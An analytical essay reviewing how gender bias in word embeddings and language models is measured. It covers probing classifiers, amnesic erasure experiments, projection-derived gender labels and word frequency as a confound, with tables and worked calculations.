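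Karvonen and Marks found the same problem with hiring. Four language models showed almost no bias in simple tests, where the prompt contained a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. The gaps of up to 12% appeared when the prompt also included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Someone who had run only the simple tests would have concluded that the models were fair. If a probe had found gender in the vectors, that person would at least have had a reason to keep testing.

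### Erasing a property and measuring the output

A correlation across models doesn't show that any one model uses what a probe finds. A more direct test is to erase the property and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, whose training task is to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors.
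2. Erase the property by iterative nullspace projection, until a linear probe can no longer do better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen directions, to see how much damage any deletion of that size would do.
5. Add the true labels back to the altered vectors and retrain the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the damage.

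| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified where phrases start about as accurately as the 2019 SVM sorted ELMo's vectors by gender, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across six grammatical and naming properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of erasure (p = 0.87).

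The phrase result has two limits. First, word prediction was so accurate because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random erasure did. Second, in this experiment they erased the information only from the final vectors. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, a possibility they raise and examine separately.

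Erasure can also remove more than the property it targets. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, nullspace projection made 779 projections on vectors with only 768 coordinates. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammar. A gentler method, which removes one direction per class based on the class averages, needed 41 projections. Accuracy then fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random projections. This indicates that BERT does use grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries.

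For gender, the strongest removal experiment is Karvonen and Marks's edit to the internal vectors of hiring models. If u is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the male and female averages along it, each vector v becomes

v′ = v − (u·v − b)u.

Since u·v′ = b for every input, every résumé ends up at the same point on the gender direction. The edit uses the midpoint because simply deleting the component left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by less than half a percent for two of the models and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma-3. Where the models were already unbiased, it changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points, so it had not simply broken the models.

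They had found the directions in a separate set of artificial examples, some of which explicitly stated the person's race and gender. When names were removed and race was only implied, models still favored some candidates based on whether they belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or of a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. Editing the race direction reduced this bias too. This is close to what the 2019 researchers feared, a model that infers a group from an indirect cue and acts on it, though the cue here pointed to race.

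*The Birth of Bias* (2022) also reports that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM language model, a simpler relative of ELMo, changed the model's downstream bias. In that model, the encoded information did affect behavior. None of these studies erased implicit gender from ELMo and measured the result, so it is still unknown whether ELMo's word predictions rely on the information the 2019 SVM detected.

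### When a mere mention changes the answer

The best evidence that implicit gender affects current models comes from a study that used no probe. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) examines semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt influences the answer. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may say he works as a school bus driver.

One explanation is that the model is building a profile of the man, even if it does so badly. Researchers tested this by comparing prompts like "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is" with prompts like "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's liking for koalas should have no bearing on Michael's favorite food, but all nine models still leaned towards answers related to the irrelevant word, and four did so more than when both sentences were about the same person.

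They then replaced koalas with 124 things that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. Each appeared in two kinds of sentence:

- direct, where the person engages with it: "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store";
- indirect, where it is only part of the scene: "Someone walked past a cosmetics store".

A matching control sentence left out the gender-associated thing, as in "Someone was walking down the street". The model was then asked for the person's likely gender and could decline to guess. In the indirect condition, female-associated things raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 things, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large in the indirect condition as in the direct one.

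The indirect condition gives better evidence of bias than the direct one. Guessing "female" in the direct condition could be reasonable because more women than men shop at cosmetics stores, but walking past one reveals almost nothing about a person.

Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities four models gave to "she" and "he" as the next word. The indirect sentences raised the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun by 0.66 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The direct sentences raised them by 0.81, a factor of about 2.2 in the odds. The gender-neutral things used as a control also shifted the odds slightly towards "she", but this shift cancels out in an average over both female and male associations.

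This answers the claim that implicit gender in a model's vectors might go unused, at least for these models. It also connects with the static embeddings of 2019, since the gender that Chen and colleagues assigned to each of the 124 things matched its association in GloVe. But they did not probe the models' vectors, so they can't tell whether a model with more readable gender shifts its answers more. A guess about a stranger's gender is also not itself a harmful decision.

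### What a later program might use

Gonen and Goldberg's résumé argument is also a reply to the demand for behavioural evidence, because a future classifier may rely on gender information that today's system ignores.

In a very similar test, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for occupation prediction on four versions of the biographies, then froze it and retrained only the top layer on the original, unbalanced data. The table gives the sum of the gaps between women and men before and after that retraining. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

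| Biographies used to fine-tune RoBERTa | Compression | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Balanced by discarding some | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Balanced by repeating some | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |

Before retraining, the model with the smallest gap was one in which gender was still easy to extract. After retraining, the order of the gaps matched the order of compression exactly. Someone using a behavioural test of the first system to choose a model for reuse would therefore have chosen the wrong one, whereas the probe would have led them to the right one. This comparison has only four rows, and the gaps varied by about 0.2 to 0.3 between runs, but over all the runs the R² between compression and this gap rose from 0.049 before retraining to 0.449 after.

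The new top layer had learned from biographies in which, for example, only 15% of the software engineers were women. In the earlier experiment with frozen RoBERTa, gender was easier to extract than from any of these four models (a compression of 10.12), yet a top layer trained on balanced biographies had a gap of only 1.62. If gender can be extracted from vectors, that is therefore a reason for caution about reusing them, but the size of the resulting bias also depends on the next user's training data.

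## Where the gender labels come from

No person labelled the words that the SVM learned to sort. Gonen and Goldberg computed each label from the word's own word2vec vector w:

label(w) = sign(w·(he − she)).

Words with a positive projection score are labelled male, and those with a negative score are labelled female. Basta and colleagues reused these labels for ELMo. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, wrongly describes the stereotyped words in Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour measure as chosen by human annotators rather than by projection score. The SVM's accuracy shows only how well it can reproduce the labels, so what that accuracy means depends on what the labels measure.

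### When the label is part of the vector

For ordinary word2vec, the test is circular, because a linear classifier with he − she as its weights would label every word correctly. An SVM only has to learn weights close to these to score well.

Using only extreme words makes this easier. The 2,500 words at each end make up 9.5% of the 26,189-word vocabulary. If projection scores follow a normal distribution, the outer 9.5% on each side starts 1.31 standard deviations from the mean, which leaves a gap of 2.6 standard deviations between the male and female words.

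With labels made this way, a classifier would be highly accurate even on meaningless vectors. Suppose each vector were 300 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a simple classifier compared each new word with the average male and average female training vectors. Along the labelled direction, the two averages would lie about 1.78 either side of the middle. In the other 299 directions they would differ only by chance, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.55 to each word's score. A word that barely made the male list, at 1.31 along the labelled direction, would score 1.78 × 1.31 ≈ 2.3. That is about four times the noise, so the classifier would get practically every unseen word right. The 98.25% for ordinary word2vec is therefore no evidence that words of the same gender cluster together.

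Hard debiasing breaks most of this circle, but not all of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the direction g, the main component of ten pairs of words, whereas the labels come from the single pair "he" and "she". These directions are similar but not identical, so

he − she = c·g + r,

where c is a number and r is the part of he − she at right angles to g. Debiasing deletes w·g from a neutral word's vector but keeps w·r, which helped to decide the label. (The word's projection score is zero afterwards only because the method also changes the vectors for "he" and "she".) If the cosine between he − she and g were 0.9, the simple classifier would still label about 75% of the random vectors correctly after debiasing. Neither paper gives the cosine, and real vectors aren't random, but some of the 88.88% accuracy on debiased vectors may come from this leftover.

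The way the labels were chosen can't fully explain the high accuracy. K-means produced groups that matched gender for 92.5% of the debiased words, while on random vectors it would do no better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues' linear classifier was still 80.7% accurate on GloVe after they had removed the directions between ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he".

ELMo's vectors don't have this problem, because the labels come from a different model. The 86% accuracy means that two models trained on different text separate many of the same words by gender. This finding is not surprising. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) computed gender scores for 4,671 English words in two static embeddings, one trained on film and television subtitles and the other on Wikipedia. For each word, they subtracted its average similarity to eight male words from its average similarity to eight female ones. The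 two sets of scores correlated at 0.71 with each other, and less strongly with human ratings of the same words (0.63 for subtitles and 0.59 for Wikipedia).

### Why the ends say little about the middle

The 5,000 words leave out the 81% of the vocabulary that is hardest to label. A word labeled male at 0.1 standard deviations could be labeled female if the training text were slightly different, while one at 2 standard deviations would probably stay male.

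The table shows estimates of how much this selection matters. For a given correlation between the projection score and a second gender score, it lists the share of words that fall on the same side of the middle on both scores, assuming both are normally distributed.

| Correlation with projection score | All words | The 19% at the ends | The 81% in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (as between Lewis and Lupyan's two embeddings) | 75% | 95% | 70% |
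| 0.61 (as between their embeddings and human ratings, on average) | 71% | 91% | 66% |
| 0.52 (chosen to match ELMo's accuracy) | 68% | 86% | 63% |

The last row assumes that the SVM's output on ELMo is a noisy copy of the word2vec score. A probe that classifies 86% of the extreme words correctly would then classify only 63% of the rest correctly, where guessing gives 50%. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the claim "the implicit gender of words can be predicted" holds much less well for English vocabulary in general.

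The middle row is more favorable to Gonen and Goldberg. If their labels agree with human opinion about as well as Lewis and Lupyan's scores did, people would put roughly nine in ten of the extreme words on the same side as the labels do. The true figure may be lower, because the 2019 list leaves out words like "mother", on which ratings and vectors easily agree.

### What the extreme words are about

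Gonen and Goldberg print the top and bottom five of the 500 words they clustered for each gender. Among the female words, "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding" refer to women's bodies or clothes. Among the male words, "burly" describes a body, "teammates" relates to sport, and "hero" may reflect a stereotype.

Some words that are nearly gendered by definition are on the list because Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had web search in mind, treated doubtful cases as neutral. They counted clothing as neutral because people of any gender can wear it, so "bra" and "burqa" stayed in. Their base list of 218 gendered words includes "moms" but not "mums", and "heroine" but not "hero". It also omits "breastfeeding", although they say that only women breastfeed.

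Further down, the connection to gender gets harder to see. The last five of the 500 male words include "playable", "grinning" and "impersonation", and the last five female words include "watchdogs". The SVM test used 2,500 words per gender, so four fifths of its words had weaker scores than these. A typical test word is therefore less obviously connected to gender than "receptionist" or "captain".

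Topic is one way for an RBF-kernel SVM to sort such a list. Suppose that 85 of the 1,000 training words concern sport, 80 of them labelled male and 5 female. A new sports word has a similarity of 0.6 to each of these and 0.1 to every other training word. With γ = 1 and vectors of length 1, K is 0.449 for the sports words and 0.165 for the others. If all the training words have equal weight, the votes are

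- male: 80 × 0.449 + 420 × 0.165 = 105.2;
- female: 5 × 0.449 + 495 × 0.165 = 83.9.

The new word is classified as male because the unrelated words nearly cancel out, so the imbalance within the topic determines the result. Even "netball" would be classified as male, although word2vec paired it with "she" in an analogy that matched "rugby" with "he".

Gonen and Goldberg could reply that this imbalance is itself the bias, a social pattern the embedding learned from newspapers that write about sport mostly as something men do. However, one stated goal of Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing was to preserve the associations among fashion words and among football words, since an embedding that no longer grouped "goalkeeper" with "midfielder" would be of little use. A probe can therefore still find the football words after debiasing partly because the method worked as intended.

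The reply therefore justifies calling an uneven division of topics a bias, but it also means the 86% score may mostly reflect how unevenly the labels divide between topics, rather than whether ELMo distinguishes a nurse from a surgeon within medicine. Testing the SVM on topics missing from its training words, a check discussed later, would help show which of these the score reflects.

### Abstract words and single pairs

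Gender scores also vary with how concrete a word is, which has no obvious connection to women or men. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) computed gender scores for about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, including word2vec, GloVe and BERT. They compared these scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth averaged 2.83. Topic alone doesn't explain this difference, because within 33 of 35 subject areas, the most abstract third of the words leaned more male than the most concrete third. Among words for communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and female, while "justify" and "condone" were abstract and male.

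The labels also vary with part of speech. Verbs averaged 0.18 standard deviations towards the male side, and nouns for things 0.12 towards the female side. These shifts are small, but they have a larger effect at the ends of the distribution. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, about 65% of the verbs beyond the 1.31 cut-off would be male and about 60% of the nouns female. An SVM that could only tell verbs from nouns would beat guessing on these words by 10 to 15 percentage points. ELMo's vectors contain part of speech in an easily readable form, so this shortcut was available in 2019.

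Guilbeault and Desikan regard the pattern as a stereotype in its own right, which links men with reasoning and women with bodies and feelings. They support this with free associations, in which people name the first words a cue brings to mind. Abstract cues produced more masculine responses. But the two researchers scored the responses for gender with the same 12 models, so this doesn't show that people consider the words masculine.

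Their Dutch experiment shows another weakness of the 2019 labels, which depend on a single pair of words. With five pairs, Dutch gave the same result as English, a correlation of −0.27 between masculinity and concreteness. With only "man" and "vrouw" (woman), the correlation was +0.24. The male end of that axis consisted of slang for fools and layabouts, because Dutch speakers also use "man" as a casual form of address.

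"He" and "she" are a better choice in English. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked them because they are common and have few other meanings. The pair's accuracy on the crowd's stereotyped words was 89%, among the best of the ten pairs, whose accuracies ranged from 75% to 91%. Those words were the crowd's 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender, so this check also covers only clear cases.

### Labels from people

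Another way to get gender labels is to ask people to rate words. In *The Glasgow Norms*, Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018) had 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rate 5,553 English words on nine scales, including one from 1 (feminine) to 7 (masculine). About 33 people rated each word. The average gender rating was 4.12, close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so people considered most words roughly neutral.

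This makes it hard to find many clearly gendered words. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, counted a word as male or female only if its Glasgow rating was within one point of an end of the scale. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, only about 3% of the words qualify, or some 160, including explicitly gendered ones such as "daughter" and "grandpa". The 2019 list's cutoff, the outer 9.5% at each end, would include every word rated below 2.9 or above 5.3.

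The gender scores from Lewis and Lupyan's two embeddings must share something that human raters didn't see as gender. If perceived gender were all they had in common, the scores should have a correlation of about 0.63 × 0.59 = 0.37, but the actual correlation was 0.71. Noise in the ratings can't explain much of the difference, because averages over dozens of raters are stable. The Glasgow gender ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with an earlier set for the 336 words in both. Word frequency, discussed in the next section, is one candidate for the shared factor, since *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) finds that gender scores depend on it.

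The vectors and the Glasgow raters also differ on abstractness. In the vectors, masculine words tend to be more abstract, but the raters judged concrete words to be slightly more masculine (a correlation of 0.15). The word lists differ, and both effects are small for single words. Even so, when an SVM labels an abstract verb male, it may be reproducing a feature of the vectors that people don't perceive as gender.

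A probe could still do well on human labels. For *Semantic gender* (2024), Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues had ten men and ten women rate the gender of each of 24,037 Dutch words. They predicted the ratings accurately from vectors based on people's word associations, so perceived gender evidently follows a word's relations to other words, as Gonen and Goldberg supposed. A probe trained on ratings like these would test Gonen and Goldberg's claim more directly, because a high score could not come from a pattern that two language models share but people don't recognise as gender.

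However, the ratings depend on the raters. About 70% of the Glasgow ratings came from women, and the average rater was in their early twenties. The raters also tended to rate positive words as more feminine (a correlation of 0.42), so a probe trained on their ratings could succeed partly by detecting positive words. *Stereotypically thinking*, a study of Polish and English nouns, found that people whose gender-role identity was "undifferentiated" rated stereotypically feminine words as less feminine than other people did. The difference was about a fifth to a quarter of the gap in ratings between feminine and masculine words.

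A rating scale can record that a word is neutral. *SocioLex-CZ*, a study of Czech words and images, notes that raters in the Dutch study put "knoop" (button) in the middle. Labelling words by the sign of a projection score makes every word either male or female. The score is the difference between a word's closeness to "he" and its closeness to "she", so a word equally close to both gets zero whether it is strongly associated with both or with neither. The score also can't represent associations with non-binary people. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method can in principle use sets of three or more words instead of pairs, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* mentions an extension of this kind for non-binary gender. The 2019 classifiers had only two labels, so they could not have detected a bias about non-binary people in ELMo, however strong it was.

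## Word frequency as a rival explanation

Two embeddings could encode similar information about how common a word is even if people perceived nothing about its gender. An SVM could partly separate male-labelled from female-labelled words by frequency alone, but only if the labels correlate with frequency (for example, if male-labelled words are more common) and the vectors encode it.

Consider a classifier that only knows whether a word lies above some frequency cut, and labels common words male and rare words female. If a share p of the male-labelled words and a share q of the female-labelled words lie above the cut, and there are equally many of each, its accuracy is

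(p + 1 − q)/2.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the accuracy is 60%. To reach ELMo's 85.56%, the shares would have to differ by 71 percentage points (2 × 0.8556 − 1 = 0.711).

An SVM also has to work out the frequency from the vector. If it puts a word on the correct side of the cut with probability r, whatever the word's label, its accuracy is

½ + ½(2r − 1)(p − q).

This accuracy is 50% if the labels are unrelated to frequency (p = q) or if frequency can't be predicted from the vectors (r = 0.5). With r = 0.9, the 60% in the example falls to 58%.

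### Gender scores in shuffled text

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* tests whether gender scores depend on word frequency. It uses the same kind of score as Lewis and Lupyan, in which positive means female. The researchers sorted words into frequency bins, each covering half a power of ten (for example, 1,000 to about 3,160 occurrences), and divided each bin's mean score by its standard deviation to get an effect size.

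In a published GloVe table, gender scores moved steadily from male to female as words got rarer. Roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male, with large effect sizes. When the researchers trained their own GloVe and word2vec embeddings on English Wikipedia, common words leaned male in both.

This could have reflected a real pattern in the text, if common words occur more often in writing about men. To test this, the researchers shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random. "Captain" then occurred as often as before, but next to random words, so the text had no gender associations left to learn. Averaged over five shuffles, the scores still became more male as frequency rose, in both GloVe and word2vec. The effect sizes were large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

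The researchers' explanation is that embeddings record frequency as well as meaning, and that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia against 3.5 million for "she". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one coordinate records frequency and is 0.5 for "he" and 0.4 for "she". For a word whose value on this coordinate is f, the coordinate adds f × (0.5 − 0.4) to the projection score, regardless of the word's meaning. A common word with f = 0.5 moves 0.05 towards the male side, and a rare word with f = −0.3 moves 0.03 towards the female side.

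The study also tried a measure that uses counts instead of vectors:

log [P(x | female words) / P(x | male words)],

where P(x | female words) is the probability that a word near a female word is x. If "table" makes up 200 of the 1 million words near female words and 600 of the 3 million near male words, both probabilities are 0.0002 and the score is zero. It makes no difference that the text mentions men three times as often. This measure showed no clear trend with frequency in either the real or the shuffled Wikipedia, only a slight male lean throughout.

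However, counts capture only direct associations, so they would miss a link between "receptionist" and women that runs through "nurse" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg's argument is about such links.

In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) found that 77% of the 1,000 most common words in another GloVe table leaned male, compared with 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. They call this direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. The shuffling experiment makes that doubtful, because a similar pattern appeared in meaningless text. The pattern still reflects the fact that people write more about men than about women, but one can measure that by counting pronouns. The pattern doesn't show that any particular word has a male stereotype.

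### Thinning out "he"

Valentini and colleagues then changed the frequency of one word without changing its typical contexts. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" stayed above 3 million. They trained new vectors on each version and scored 4,384 words from the Glasgow ratings. They based the scores only on the pair "she" and "he", as in the 2019 labels.

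In GloVe, common words moved towards whichever pronoun was now more frequent, and rare words towards the less frequent one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" came out more female than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to come out more male than "wrestler". The invented frequency coordinate would have the same effect, because if its value for "he" falls below its value for "she", the difference between them turns negative and every word's shift reverses.

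In FastText, every word leaned female once "he" was rare enough, but in word2vec, only the scores of very common words changed much.

### How far the 2019 labels follow frequency

The difference between GloVe and word2vec matters because the ELMo test's labels came from the word2vec table for Google News. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* covers that table too. The large shift towards male was confined to the 100 most common words, and rarer words had only a small lean towards female. (In the shuffled Wikipedia, by contrast, the large shift affected nearly 12,000 words.)

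Even if all 100 of those words were on Gonen and Goldberg's list and labelled male, they would be only 4% of its 2,500 male words. A classifier that recognised only those words would score (0.04 + 1 − 0)/2 = 52%.

The small lean among the other words could contribute more. Suppose the rarer half of the vocabulary is more female than the more common half by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect. Among the extreme words that Gonen and Goldberg selected, about 59% of the male words and 41% of the female words would then come from the more common half, and a classifier that used only frequency would be 59% accurate. For it to reach 85.56%, the halves would have to differ by nearly one standard deviation.

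The word counts in Basta's doctoral thesis allow a rough check on the actual list. They imply that the WMT13 news corpus contained about 80% of the male-labelled words and 58% of the female-labelled ones. The missing words are presumably rarer on the whole, so presence in the corpus can serve as the frequency cutoff. The table compares the result with figures from Caliskan and colleagues' counts for GloVe.

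| Words | Frequency cut | Male words above it | Female words above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all words | 10,000 most common of 100,000 | 11.8% | 7.8% | 52.0% |
| GloVe, strongly gendered words only | 10,000 most common of 100,000 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 51.4% |
| The 2019 list | Found in WMT13 news | 80% | 58% | 61% |

The GloVe figures are low because the great majority of both male and female words fall below the cutoff, even though most very common words lean male. A cutoff nearer the middle might do somewhat better. The 61% may partly reflect topic, since newspapers cover football more than watercolours. It still suggests the male words on the 2019 list are somewhat more common, but the 22-point gap is far below 71.

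### Frequency in static vectors

Static vectors clearly reflect word frequency. Valentini and colleagues took word2vec vectors of words from every frequency range and found the two directions in which they varied most. Both directions were closely related to frequency, even more clearly so in vectors trained on shuffled text.

They also measured the average similarity between words of different frequencies in shuffled text, where it should have been the same at every frequency. In word2vec, GloVe and fastText, common words were especially similar to each other. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. The dependence remained when they replaced cosine with the distance between vectors, which an RBF-kernel SVM uses.

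Their explanation is based on how often training adjusts each vector. A rare word's vector gets few adjustments and probably stays near its random starting point for a while, whereas a common word's vector moves early and often. Shuffled text has no real contexts to learn, so frequency becomes the main difference between words as training continues.

### Removing a component before debiasing

Removing frequency as well during debiasing would show how much of the remaining gender information disappears with it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) attempted something close to this in *Double-Hard Debias*. They suspected that frequency distorts the gender direction, so that hard debiasing removes the wrong direction. To test this, they trained GloVe on a text in which every sentence containing "boy" appeared twice. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, while the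 one between "man" and "woman" changed by only 1.8%.

Their method works as follows:

1. Find the principal components of the vectors, which earlier research had linked to frequency.
2. Remove one component, apply hard debiasing, and use k-means to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups.
3. Put that component back and repeat with the next one.
4. Permanently remove the component whose removal made the groups match gender least, then apply hard debiasing.

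For GloVe this was the second component, and for word2vec it was the eighth. The table shows how well the k-means groups matched gender.

| Vectors and words per gender | Ordinary | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 | 100% | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| GloVe, 500 | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| GloVe, 1,000 | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| word2vec, 100 | 100% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| word2vec, 500 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
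| word2vec, 1,000 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 56.7% |

Removing the extra component helped in every row. It also narrowed a coreference system's WinoBias gap, which was 29.0 points with ordinary GloVe, 19.7 after hard debiasing and 7.7 with the new method. So the component was related to gender, but it isn't clear that it represented word frequency, because Wang and colleagues chose it by its effect on the k-means score and didn't measure its correlation with frequency. They also chose it using the 500 most gendered words, which favors their method in the rows with 500 words.

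The k-means result is hard to explain by a frequency component unrelated to the labels. K-means splits words along the largest differences, so removing a difference unrelated to gender should make gender easier to find. The component may have separated male-labelled from female-labelled words, perhaps by topic. Or it may have distorted the gender direction, as Wang and colleagues believe, in which case removing it let hard debiasing delete more gender information. Neither possibility would show that the SVM relied on frequency, and Wang and colleagues did not run the SVM test.

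### Frequency in contextual vectors

The evidence on contextual vectors is less direct, and most of it concerns BERT and later models rather than ELMo. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took BERT's vectors for 39,621 words in ten sentences each and measured the smallest sphere that would contain each word's ten vectors. More common words tended to have larger spheres (the correlation with log frequency was 0.62).

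As a result, cosine understates how similar common words are. In one dataset, experts judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In the tenth of examples with the most common words, they judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, while a cosine threshold classified only 25% that way. This is roughly the reverse of the problem with static vectors, where common words come out too similar.

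In an earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), three of the same researchers, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, trained a linear probe to tell which of 1,000 words a BERT vector belonged to, with one training example per word. The probe was wrong 3% of the time for rare words and 40% of the time for words that occurred over 10 million times in BERT's training text. Common words are harder to recognise because their vectors vary more.

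Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found the same pattern with names. They put 3,757 first names into the same 1,000 sentences, so that context could not explain any differences. In BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, rarer names had more similar vectors across sentences, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.76. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) withdrew a different result, about how much the vectors change between layers, because of a coding error. Wolfe and Caliskan also cite an earlier study of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo as showing that the vectors of the most frequent words vary most with context.

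Gender and frequency are correlated in names. In Wikipedia, the median count was 5,968 for white women's names and 28,455 for white men's. The 2019 list excluded words with capital letters, so the SVM could not have used this gap.

The SVM also couldn't measure how much a word's vectors vary, because Basta and colleagues gave it only one vector per word, but it could use that vector's length. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the size of the sphere with the average length of a word's vectors, and *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) suggests that cosine underestimates the similarity between common words because their vectors are longer. An RBF kernel is sensitive to length, so an SVM could probably get some information about frequency from a single BERT vector. The same may be true of ELMo, but these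 studies don't establish it.

ELMo also learned from different text than word2vec. The labels could depend on how common a word was in Google News, which word2vec was trained on, while ELMo's vectors would reflect how common it was in ELMo's own training text. Words that are common in one are usually common in the other, but any mismatch would make frequency less useful for predicting the labels.

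More recent models still respond to frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested large language models on whether one statement follows from another. The models made more mistakes when the words' frequencies did not fit the usual pattern for the right answer, and fine-tuning on this kind of task strengthened the effect. Frequency can therefore affect what a model does, but this result does not show that frequency and gender are confounded in its vectors.

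Whether word frequency is linked to gender bias depends on the model. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo) scored common English words in five recent embedding models.

| Model | Male share, top 100 words | Male share, top 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 86% | 54% |
| Cohere | 79% | 67% |
| Google | 69% | 71% |
| Microsoft | 83% | 86% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 37% |

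Only BGE and Cohere show the decline found in GloVe. Labels made from the Google, Microsoft or OpenAI vectors would apparently be only weakly related to word frequency, at least over this range.

### What frequency could add to the ELMo score

A frequency cue can contribute to the SVM's accuracy without explaining all of it. Suppose the cue would score 60% by itself, the SVM's other information is independent of it, and both are normally distributed within each gender. An accuracy of 85.56% means that each gender's average lies 1.061 standard deviations from the boundary, and an accuracy of 60% corresponds to 0.253. When a classifier combines independent cues in the best way, the squares of these distances add up, so the other information alone would give

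√(1.061² − 0.253²) ≈ 1.030,

which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.9%. Losing the frequency cue would cost the SVM less than one percentage point. For the other information to be worth only 70%, frequency alone would have to score about 82%.

Frequency could therefore explain a small part of the ELMo result, but nothing known about the word2vec labels suggests that it could explain most of it. Frequency is a more serious concern for GloVe, where the dependence extends across the whole vocabulary, and therefore for Gonen and Goldberg's results with GN-GloVe. Basta and colleagues did not measure the frequencies of their words or match the male and female words for frequency, so we don't know how much frequency contributed to the 85.56% accuracy.

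## Word endings and gendered words in the sentence

Word frequency is an indirect clue to a gender label. ELMo's vectors gave the SVM two more direct clues, the word's spelling and any gendered words near it in the sentence. Word2vec vectors offer neither, because word2vec treats "waitress" as a single symbol and gives it the same vector in every sentence. An SVM that relied on these clues could do well on ELMo's vectors even if ELMo didn't associate "receptionist" or "captain" with a gender.

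### Endings and shared stems

One of the letter filters in ELMo's first layer could respond to a final "-ess", so an SVM trained on "waitress" could recognise "stewardess" by its spelling. The ending isn't a reliable clue to gender, since "process", "success" and "business" have it too.

Gonen and Goldberg's list should contain few such words anyway, because they removed the words that Bolukbasi and colleagues had classed as gendered by definition. Words with a common stem, such as "diet" and "diets", are a likelier problem. The SVM trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 words, so if a test word has one relative on the list, there is a 20% chance that the SVM trained on it. Suppose that every word had one relative, and that the SVM was always right when it had seen the relative. Its accuracy on the other 80% of the test words would then be

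(0.8556 − 0.20)/0.80 ≈ 0.82.

Even under these generous assumptions, shared stems add less than four points. With three relatives per word, the figure would fall to 72%, but few words have that many.

The follow-up experiments in Basta's thesis also suggest that spelling added little, since including ELMo's spelling-based layer made little difference to the SVM's accuracy.

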